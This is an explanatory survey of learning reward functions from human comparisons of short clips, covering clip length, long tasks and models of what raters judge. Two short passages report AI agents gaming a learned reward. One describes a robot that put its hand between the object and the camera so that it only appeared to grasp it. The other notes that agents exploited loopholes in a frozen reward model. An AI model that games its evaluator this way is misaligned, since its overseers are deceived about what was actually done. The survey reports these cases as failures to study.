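# Reward Learning from Human Comparisons: Long Tasks, Simple Goals and Transfer to New Domains

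## How a reward function is learned from comparisons of clips

Reward learning from human comparisons trains an AI agent when nobody can write its goal as a formula. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network learns from their choices to score behaviour, and the agent learns to behave in ways that score higher. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to modern neural networks and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts how the same idea, applied to text, was later used to train ChatGPT and many of the chatbots that followed.

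### Agents, policies and rewards

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a physics simulation, a game or a real room. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of observations and actions from one full run. After each action the agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how well that step went, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible.

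The first example in Lambert's textbook is a thermostat. The observation is the room's temperature, and the action is switching the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many runs, without a programmer writing the rule, the policy settles on something like "on below 70, off above".

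Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that the agent maximises

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Christiano and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 for Atari, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% as much as an immediate one. They set it to 0.995 for the simulated robots, so a reward at the same delay is worth about 61% as much.

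Games come with a reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its running example, in which the observation is the image on the screen and the reward is the points scored. Most tasks people care about have no score. Christiano and colleagues mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. For these tasks, someone would have to write a formula that computes the reward from the robot's sensors, and a formula that is only roughly right can lead the robot to satisfy it without doing what the person wanted.

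An agent can learn from demonstrations, but a person can't demonstrate a task for a body that has many joints and doesn't resemble a human one. Having a person rate everything the agent does is impractical because deep reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person's answers train a separate network, the reward model, which then supplies a reward at all the steps nobody watched.

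In 2012, Akrour and colleagues asked for preferences between whole trajectories, on small problems where the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with neural networks and the whole trajectories with clips a second or two long. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

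### The training loop

The 2017 system keeps two networks, the policy and the reward model, and runs three processes side by side.

In one process, the policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy using the reward model's output in place of the environment's reward. Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy to make actions that turned out well more likely, because these methods work better when the reward keeps changing during training.

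Another process cuts pairs of clips, which most papers call segments, from those trajectories and sends them to a person. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task), and the Atari clips lasted about 1.7 seconds (25 steps). The two clips in a pair generally start from different situations, which makes them harder to compare but means the researchers don't have to reset the environment to a chosen state. The person has four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell.

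Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a short description of each task, and for Atari they first had to play the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. Researchers have since disputed what people really judge in such a comparison.

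The remaining process fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the agent's training uses the updated model immediately. At the start, the policy is random and the clips mostly show flailing. A quarter of the robot comparisons came from that stage. The rest came in as the agent improved, and the rate of requests fell to half its initial level after two million steps.

Online feedback means collecting comparisons of the agent's current behaviour throughout training. It matters because, as the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that no earlier clip showed. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, explained that if people stop comparing clips too early, the reward model has to extrapolate to those situations and can score them far too high.

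The person still sees very little of what the agent does. A full Atari run took 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover about half a percent of them.

### From choices to a reward

The reward model gives every step a number, $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$, from the observation and the action. (In Atari it scores the last four screen images instead.) People never supply such numbers; they only say which clip they prefer. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for working out scores from paired comparisons. Add up the predicted rewards in each clip. The probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is then

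$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Suppose the rewards in the first clip add up to 1.5 and those in the second to 0.5. The exponentials of these sums are about 4.48 and 1.65, so the model predicts that the person will pick the first clip with probability 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, so 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%. A difference of zero gives 50% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

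Adding the same constant to the reward of every step does not change the formula's predictions when the clips are equally long, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the output to an average of zero and a constant spread before the agent trained on it. The formula also uses only the sum of the rewards in each clip, so a single comparison cannot distinguish one high-reward step and 24 low-reward steps from 25 middling steps with the same total.

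Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ so that its predictions agree with the recorded answers. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons in the database $\mathcal D$:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\mathcal D} \Big( \mu(1) \log p + \mu(2) \log (1 - p) \Big)$$

Here p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and μ records the person's answer. If the person chose the first clip, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0. If the person called a tie, both are one half. "Can't tell" answers are not added to the database. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip, as predicted, and 1.31 if the person picks the second. The surprising answer also produces a larger correction to the model, because the gradient with respect to the gap between the two sums equals the error in the predicted probability, which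 is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious, and the plain Bradley–Terry model treats such a slip as nearly impossible. With a gap of 10 between the sums, one slip would add a loss of 10 and pull the whole fit towards it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, picking each clip half the time. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 times the original plus 0.05. The 73% in the example drops to 71%, no prediction exceeds 95%, and the loss from the slip falls from 10 to about 3.

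They also trained several reward models, usually three. Each learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all. They rescaled each model's output separately and averaged the results to get the agent's reward. The models' predictions tend to differ where comparisons are scarce, so the system also used them to choose which pairs to show the person. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent the person those on which the predictions differed most. This was a crude way of finding informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

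### Labels from people and labels from a program

To test this method, researchers use a benchmark with a known scoring rule, called the true reward. They hide the true reward from the agent and use it only to grade the result. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues covered the score display because a network could have read the reward from it. They also withheld the signal that a life or a game had ended, because that signal alone reveals a lot about the goal.

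When the true reward is known, a program can also replace the human labellers. It adds up the true reward in each of two clips and picks the clip with the higher total. Most experiments in the field rely on these synthetic labels because they cost nothing, arrive at once and contain no mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept this practice because testing every new algorithm on people would take far too long, but they object that a flawless labeller is unrealistic. They built simulated labellers with human-like faults. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another puts more weight on the end of a clip, and others declare ties or skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good. Ties and skipped pairs did little harm, and they helped on a hard four-legged walking task. Wrong answers often made both of the leading algorithms tested perform much worse.

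Synthetic labels raise a method's score on some tasks but not on others. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained on seven robot datasets with each kind of label and got an average score of 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the difference came from two walking datasets; the score on one fell from 108.1 with synthetic labels to 90.8 with human ones. Scores on the other five were about level. For an eighth dataset, of a hopping robot, their main experiments used human labels because none of the methods they tried worked there with any number of synthetic ones. People can know things about good movement that the benchmark's scoring rule leaves out. A result with synthetic labels is therefore decent evidence about the algorithm but weaker evidence about how it will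 do with human labels.

### What the 2017 experiments found

The first test was a set of eight control tasks in a physics simulator, from balancing a pole to making a four-legged robot walk. With 700 comparisons from people, the agents came close to agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were between half as useful and equally as useful as synthetic ones generated by a program, except on the four-legged Ant task, where the human comparisons worked better. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the learned reward was easier to train on because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to high reward, an effect known as shaping.

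The evidence for the human results in this comparison is limited. Each comes from a single training run, whereas the synthetic results are averages of five, and one of the authors did the labelling for two of the eight tasks.

Results on the seven Atari games were mixed. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game.

| Game | Outcome |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 synthetic labels matched the true reward or came close |
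| Seaquest | Synthetic labels got near the true reward, but more slowly |
| Qbert | The same with synthetic labels; with human labels the agent never beat the first level |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Synthetic labels never matched the true reward, though the agent improved a lot |
| Enduro | Human labels beat training on the true reward |

On most of the games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often they matched a synthetic set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to labelling errors, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that left parts of training with few labels. For Qbert, they suspected the cause was that clips of that length are confusing. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues listed Qbert and Breakout as games where the system "failed to work at all". That is hard to reconcile with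 the Breakout scores of 20 to 50 that Christiano and colleagues report, unless the announcement was referring to training with human labels, since those scores came from synthetic ones.

The method became famous for a result on a task with no true reward to check against. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons given in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped less gracefully. They gave the backflip feedback themselves, so the result is not evidence about untrained labellers, but it does show that a person can teach a movement that is easy to recognise and awkward to define. They also used 800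 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon stop being worthwhile.

Later researchers still tried to reduce the number of human labels needed, mostly without changing the formula. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same loop, with the same Bradley–Terry model and loss, to train agents for several labellers who want different things, and fits a separate reward model to each labeller's comparisons. Luu and colleagues use only ten human or synthetic labels. A network trained on ordinary video finds unlabelled clips that resemble the labelled ones, and the method copies the preferences to thousands of new pairs. A real robot arm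 trained from five human comparisons lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts with this copying, and in five of ten without it.

Lambert describes Bradley–Terry reward models as the standard choice for tuning language models to human preferences. The set-up is simpler than in control. The whole response to a prompt replaces the clip and gets a single score, and the discount factor is normally 1.

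It is unclear how far a learned reward can be trusted outside the conditions of these experiments. One doubt concerns long tasks, where the task horizon, the number of steps over which the agent's behaviour matters, can be far longer than a clip. One clip shows only 25 steps. At the Atari discount factor of 0.99, if rewards arrive evenly, 78% of their discounted total comes after the first 25 steps. This raises the question of whether judgements of clips a second or two long can teach an agent what is good over a whole game.

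A learned reward can go wrong even when the goal fits into one short sentence and anyone can recognise success. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The 2017 work trained each reward model alongside a single agent in a single environment, and used the true reward to evaluate the agent's behaviour rather than the reward model itself. This leaves open whether the same reward model would work, without further comparisons, for a new agent trained from scratch or for a different robot, task or domain.

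## How the length of clips affects learning on long tasks

Whether short clips can teach a long task depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse. The task horizon is the length of the task, the clip length is the length of each segment being compared, and the discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent looks during training. The weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1−γ), so the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995.

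In a video game, the length of the game, the agent's horizon and the length of the clips can differ widely. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), an expert's recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge lasted about 3,600 steps on average, or four minutes. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, and the labellers saw clips of 25 steps.

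An agent can learn a long task from short clips because the reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than the person comparing clips, connects early actions with later rewards. If people prefer clips in which an enemy ship gets shot, the reward model learns to give the shot a high reward, and the agent can discover the manoeuvres that lead to it by trial and error, even if no clip shows both. But everything that matters has to show up in some clip as visibly good or bad, and with roughly the right weight.

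### What a two-second clip leaves out

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish, picks up divers and has to surface before the air runs out. In a clip under two seconds long, a surfacing submarine looks like one that has stopped shooting, because the benefit of surfacing comes later, when the submarine still has air.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues told labellers to judge only what they saw and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, even if one agent had more lives left than the other. If a clip started just after the agent had died, labellers were to treat it as average play. These rules make answers consistent, but they also deliberately exclude any judgement about what happens after the clip.

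In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, the agent never learned to surface in Seaquest. It scored about 500 points, against 12,400 for the same kind of agent trained on the game's own score. One reason they give is that they hid the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, so the agent gained more from the extra shooting time than it lost to the penalty. The other is that comparisons failed to convey how much more it is worth to bring a full load of divers to the surface than to shoot another fish, since comparing a clip worth 100 points with one worth 10 gives the same result as comparing a clip worth 11 with one worth 10. Clip length therefore explains only part of the failure, though a clip that lasted until the air ran out would at least have shown the consequence of staying down.

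Short clips can also be hard to compare. *STAIR* (2025), a method for robot tasks with several stages, addresses the problem that one clip may come from an early stage and the other from a late one. One of its experiments used 20-step clips, each about a second long, from tasks that took 100 steps to complete.

### The clip-length tests of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons of single steps instead of clips on their simulated robots. With 700 synthetic labels, the agents did much worse, and matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. A likely reason is that comparing two 1.5-second clips gives the reward model information about 30 to 120 steps at once, rather than two. Confusion among labellers can't be the reason, because a program gave the labels.

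They also reported that when people compared the clips, longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Both can be true because a longer clip gives the person more information, but the person still answers only "left" or "right". They published no figures for this, so it's hard to know how large either effect was.

Christiano and colleagues chose their clip length based on labellers' time. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so shortening the clip further saved no time. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in line with the length of the clip, and they tried to choose the shortest clip for which this was true. The familiar clip of a second or two is therefore a compromise about human attention, and the task horizon played no part in it. People marking faults in generated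 robot videos for *RoboGaze* (2026) still needed five to six times as long for a one-minute clip as for a ten-second one.

In a more recent test, short clips reduced performance less. Adikari and colleagues allowed 300 comparisons per labeller and tried clips of 50, 35 and 1 steps. Their agents performed well even with single steps, and somewhat better with longer clips, perhaps because the reward model had more context to learn from. The effect of using single steps evidently depends on the task and the algorithm.

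### Games in which rewards are rare

Ibarz and colleagues applied the 2017 method to harder games. They kept six of the original seven games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which they chose because an agent is unlikely to find the rewards by trial and error. Each run lasted 50 million steps. Runs with the most feedback used 6,800 comparisons of 25-step clips, 500 of them collected before the main training began. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many comparisons.

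The researchers trained some agents from comparisons alone. Others first imitated recordings of an expert's play, three to nine per game, before training on comparisons. In another variant, the program generated extra labels by ranking clips of the expert above clips of the agent's early play. Most of the labels were synthetic, but contractors supplied the comparisons in some runs, always for agents that had started from demonstrations.

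In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Hero, adding more comparisons didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations. With demonstrations and the extra labels, the agents reached about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

It isn't clear from the experiment whether the failures came from the 25-step clips or from poor exploration. If an agent never reaches the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, none of its clips will show it doing so, however long they are. Even an agent with the same demonstrations and full access to the score reached only 4,640 points in that game, while the expert averaged 33,220. In Private Eye, the agent trained from comparisons beat the one trained on the score, which got 42,500 points.

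Clip length affects how often comparisons end in ties. When neither clip contains any points, the synthetic labeller calls them equal, and in these two games a high proportion of the pairs ended that way. Suppose points turn up at random, once every 500 steps on average. A 25-step clip then has about a 5% chance of containing any, so about 90% of pairs are ties. With single steps the figure would be 99.6%, and with 1,000-step clips about 2%. A tie trains the reward model to give both clips the same total, but thousands of ties between clips without points provide little information about where the points are. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties never made up a large majority of their data, and credited this to comparing clips instead of single states. Longer clips would reduce ties further, but the reward model would have to divide each judgement among more steps.

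Wrong labels probably also do more harm when few labels are informative. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, scores barely fell in most games but dropped significantly in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Agreement over 25 steps and over 1,000

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained only on 25-step clips could still predict total reward correctly over much longer stretches of play. They took trained agents, stopped updating both the policy and the reward model, and let the agents play. They then summed the predicted and true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and plotted one sum against the other. With a perfect reward model, every point would fall on a straight line.

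With synthetic labels, the two rewards agreed reasonably well in most games, and better over 1,000 steps than over 25. In the racing game Enduro, they also agreed well when the labels came from humans, especially over the longer stretches.

Christiano and colleagues had suspected that short clips of Qbert confuse people. In the game, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its tiles. Over 25 steps, the reward learned from human labels missed fine distinctions that the reward learned from synthetic labels captured, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. So people did lose detail in short clips, as suspected, but that detail wasn't needed to tell good play from bad in the long run, since both rewards tracked the score well over 1,000 steps. Hero showed a similar pattern.

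Predicted and true reward totals should agree better over longer stretches. A reward model that assigns the reward for an event a few steps too early or too late will often get the total for a 25-step clip wrong, because the reward falls on the other side of the clip's boundary. A stretch of 1,000 steps is as long as 40 clips, so few events fall near its edges, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

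This is good evidence that clip length doesn't limit the task horizon, at least when rewards come often. But the check covers only the kind of play that the trained agent produced, and for synthetic labels it used the best training run. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from human labels didn't match the score. Agents can also still exploit timing errors that cancel out when rewards are added up. Ibarz and colleagues link the poor short-range agreement to the loopholes that new agents found when they trained on a frozen reward model.

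### How finely to cut a long run

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) is a theoretical study of how many clips a run should be cut into. It divides a run of H steps into m equal clips, and a judge rates each clip separately with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The chance of a thumbs up rises with the clip's total reward, along the same S-shaped curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses for the difference in reward between two clips.

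They prove that the reward an agent forgoes while learning, compared with the best policy, contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where r_max is the largest reward a single step can have. H/m is the clip length, so the factor grows exponentially as clips get longer. With runs of 1,000 steps and r_max = 0.1, it is 148 for ten clips of 100 steps and 3.5 for 40 clips of 25 steps. The cause is the flat ends of the S-curve. A long clip can collect so much reward that the judge gives a thumbs up almost regardless, and then a slightly better clip gets the same answer as a slightly worse one. If the judge reports the total reward as a number instead, the problem disappears and the number of clips hardly matters.

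*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to tasks with too many situations to list. It also lets the algorithm choose where to cut each run, and finds that equal lengths do best. Its lower limit on the loss, which no algorithm can beat, multiplies the exponential factor by the square root of m. In the example above, the product is 469 for ten clips, 22 for 40 clips and 33 for 1,000 single steps. Single steps are slightly worse than 40 clips because each step contains so little reward that the judge's answer is close to random.

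These results are measured in runs of the agent and don't account for the judge's workload, even though using 40 clips per run requires four times as many answers as using 10. They are also based on the assumption that the judge reacts only to the reward inside the clip and understands clips of any length equally well.

### SP3O and the judge's view of the future

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, August 2026) assumes a judge who also considers what comes after the clip. Its algorithm trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

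1. The current policy plays several full runs, and the algorithm cuts them into clips of L steps.
2. The algorithm draws pairs of clips, which can start from different situations, and asks a panel of judges which clip in each pair is better.
3. It runs the Bradley–Terry formula backwards to turn the votes into a gap in value. If 73% of the panel prefer one clip, the gap is 1.
4. It makes the actions in the better clip more likely, in proportion to the gap, and limits how far the policy can move in one update.

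The judges value a clip at the discounted reward inside it plus their estimate of the reward that will follow if the same policy continues. Suppose a robot walks towards its goal in one clip and away from it in another, and its average distance from the goal is the same in both. The rewards inside the clips may be equal, but a judge who looks ahead prefers the first. A competing account is that people judge by regret, which requires knowing the best possible actions, whereas these judges only have to predict what the policy in the clip will do next.

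If the judges' estimates are right and the clips come from the current policy, updates computed from clips point on average in the same direction as updates computed from full runs, whatever the clip length. Assmus and colleagues prove this, and then work out what happens when the estimates are wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

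The square-root term is the sampling error. N is the number of steps the judges view per update. For the same N, longer clips leave fewer clips to average over, so the error grows with the square root of L. A smaller δ makes the guarantee more certain, but it also increases the factor log(2/δ) and therefore the bound. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so 1/(1−γ) is the highest value that a clip and everything after it can have.

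The remaining part is the judges' error, where ν is the largest mistake they can make about the reward still to come. Their estimate applies to the last step of the clip, so the mistake is multiplied by γ once for each of the L − 1 steps before it. A one-step clip has no earlier steps, so the mistake isn't reduced.

With γ = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100. Suppose the judges can be wrong by ν = 10 and δ is 0.05, so that log(2/δ) is 3.69. The bound then comes to:

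| Clip length L | N = 100,000 viewed steps | N = 1,000,000 viewed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| 25 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| 135 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| 287 | 10.9 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.2 | 6.1 |

The best clip length is 135 steps for the smaller budget and 287 for the larger one. With the smaller budget, clip length hardly matters as long as clips aren't much longer than 300 steps. The larger budget has ten times as many viewed steps, which makes sampling error small enough for the judges' mistakes to dominate, and lengthening clips from 25 steps to 287 cuts the bound by more than half.

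In the formula, the best clip length depends on the discount factor, the viewing budget and the judges' foresight, but not on the task horizon, so a longer task doesn't by itself require longer clips. However, this length minimises a worst-case bound, and a different length may work better in practice.

### How SP3O did as the horizon grew

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three algorithms that also use no reward model but learn from comparisons of whole trajectories. Online DPO and P3O adjust the policy directly from these comparisons, and SP3O generalises P3O. ZPG makes a small random change to the policy and tests whether the changed version does better. Each algorithm trained simulated robots for 100 updates, and SP3O's judge viewed as many steps as the judges for Online DPO and P3O. The study measured how the average reward per step changed as the horizon got longer.

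| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | rose | rose | flat | fell |
| HalfCheetah | flat | fell | flat | fell |
| Swimmer | rose | fell | fell | fell |

The advantage of clips is clearest on Swimmer. On Ant, Online DPO also improved as the horizon grew, so comparing whole trajectories doesn't always work less well on longer tasks. At the longest horizon, SP3O beat every rival on all three robots with at least one of the three clip lengths tried (5, 20 and 50 steps). That is an easier standard to meet than beating them with one length chosen beforehand. The tests also left out robots whose runs often end early.

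A separate test on HalfCheetah, with a horizon of 1,000 steps, varied the clip length from 5 to 40 steps. The best length rose with the number of steps the judge could view, as the bound predicts. *PAWS* (2026), another method that updates the policy from whole clips, did worse each time its researchers shortened the clips used for updates, from 64 steps down to 8.

The weak point of the robot tests is that all the labels are synthetic, produced by a program with access to what happened after each clip. When the program values a clip, it adds the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect. (If one clip has fewer steps left before the end of its run, the program counts only that many later steps for both.) The label for a 20-step clip can therefore reflect hundreds of further steps, none of which count towards the viewing budget. A person would have to guess what happened in those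 steps. The robot results show that short clips can teach an agent long tasks when the judge has excellent foresight, but whether people have enough foresight remains untested.

The method of Assmus and colleagues needs more answers than people could realistically give. At a horizon of 1,000 steps, each update uses 90,000 viewed steps, or 2,250 pairs of 20-step clips. The simulated panel votes 50 times on each pair, so 100 updates take more than 11 million votes. Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 human comparisons per robot because a reward model can reuse old answers. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, and they suggest using automated judges.

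SP3O was also used to train a language model, GPT-J, to write less toxic text. Each clip was a sentence, and a toxicity classifier judged the clips. As the generated texts grew from 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments), SP3O needed fewer training steps to reduce toxicity, while Online DPO and P3O needed more. The classifier judged each sentence without the text that followed, which it didn't need because a toxic sentence is toxic on its own. This makes the task easy to judge from clips, unlike surfacing for air in Seaquest.

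### Human raters since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown human raters the same behaviour in clips of different lengths and then compared the agents trained on their answers. The most direct evidence is still the 2017 remarks about people and clip length, which came without figures.

The closest recent work is *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), in which people compared entire drives in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 for an experiment on aggressive and timid driving. The drives were between 2,040 and 12,407 steps long. The researchers then used a reward function to rank the drives based on only a piece of each one, and measured how well that ranking agreed with the human one. Pieces of 500 steps or more gave about the same result as the full drives, and shorter pieces reflected the human judgements less well. The raters always saw the whole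 drive, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged 500-step clips. The results do suggest that much of what the raters cared about was visible in a quarter of even the shortest drive, and that a clip of 25 or 50 steps would have missed some of it.

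## What people judge when they compare two clips

The standard formula for learning from comparisons assumes that a person will usually pick the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued that people instead judge how well the agent acted. Their alternative formula uses regret, the reward that the agent lost by not taking the best available actions. The choice of formula affects what a reward model learns, and on long tasks it can determine whether the agent ever finishes.

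### Partial return and regret

In an example from the 2022 paper, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid and receives a reward of −1 for every step. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time. Knox and colleagues expected their readers to prefer the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

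Regret tells the two clips apart. Let V*(s) be the most reward that the agent can still collect from situation s if it acts as well as possible from then on. For a clip that starts in situation s₀ and ends in s_L, the two quantities are

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_L)\Big)$$

Regret is the best total reward available at the start of the clip, minus the sum of what the agent collected in the clip and the best it can still collect afterwards. Suppose the goal is five steps away at the start, so V*(s₀) is −5. If the agent takes two steps towards the goal, it has three left, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away instead, it has seven left, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

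The rest of the method stays the same. Regret, with its sign reversed, replaces the reward total in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^1) - \text{regret}(\sigma^2)\big)}$$

With regrets of 0 and 4, the model predicts that people will pick the better clip 98% of the time.

In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but it also has the higher regret. The submarine in Seaquest that stays down and keeps shooting is a similar case, since the harm comes after the clip ends.

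When chance plays a part, this formula for regret gives the agent credit for luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a bad decision with a good outcome. To judge the decision, Knox and colleagues define regret through the optimal advantage of each action:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Here Q*(s,a) is the average total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Buying the ticket has a negative advantage whether or not it wins. If the outcome of every action is certain, both definitions of regret give the same number.

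Comparisons based on regret can also contain information that comparisons based on partial return lack. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. A judge who always picks the higher partial return will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so we can't tell from the answers whether the agent should gamble. A judge who goes by regret prefers the gamble when the win is 11 and the safe option when it is 9. If people's choices are noisy in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, we can infer the size of the win from how often they give each answer under partial return, but the method then depends on their errors fitting that model.

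### How people judged clips of a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested both formulas on people with a delivery game on a 10×10 grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run. Each move subtracts 1, or 2 on brick, while coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. The participants, recruited through Amazon's online job marketplace Mechanical Turk, learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving the van. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

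Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly in a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. The table gives each formula's average cross-entropy loss on comparisons held back from the fitting. It also converts that loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the formula assigned to people's actual answers.

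| Formula | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weights fitted to the answers | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret fits people's answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts individual answers well. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the formulas disagree. Allowing for a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, did not improve any of the formulas.

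The model in the last row of the table has separate weights, fitted to the data, for the value of the starting situation, the reward inside the clip and the value of the final situation. Scaled so that the largest is 1, the weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. Regret implies −1, 1 and 1, and partial return implies 0, 1 and 0. People therefore cared almost as much about where a clip ended as about what happened in it. They also allowed for how good the van's starting position was, but only about half as much as regret implies.

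Knox and colleagues then used the comparisons to learn reward functions. Both formulas led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more comparisons, but the regret formula did so more often with 18 to 90. However, computing regret requires V*, which depends on the reward function still being learned, so in principle the program has to solve the whole task again after every update. The researchers avoided this by using 70 policies worked out in advance, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder for a robot or a video game.

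The two formulas gave more similar results with longer clips. In tests on 30 random grids, a program produced error-free labels according to each formula, and the matching method learned from them. Regret gave better results for clips of one to six steps, but at 20 steps the two did about equally well. This is probably because a longer clip shows more of each action's consequences, so less depends on what happens afterwards.

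### Whether raters know the best policy

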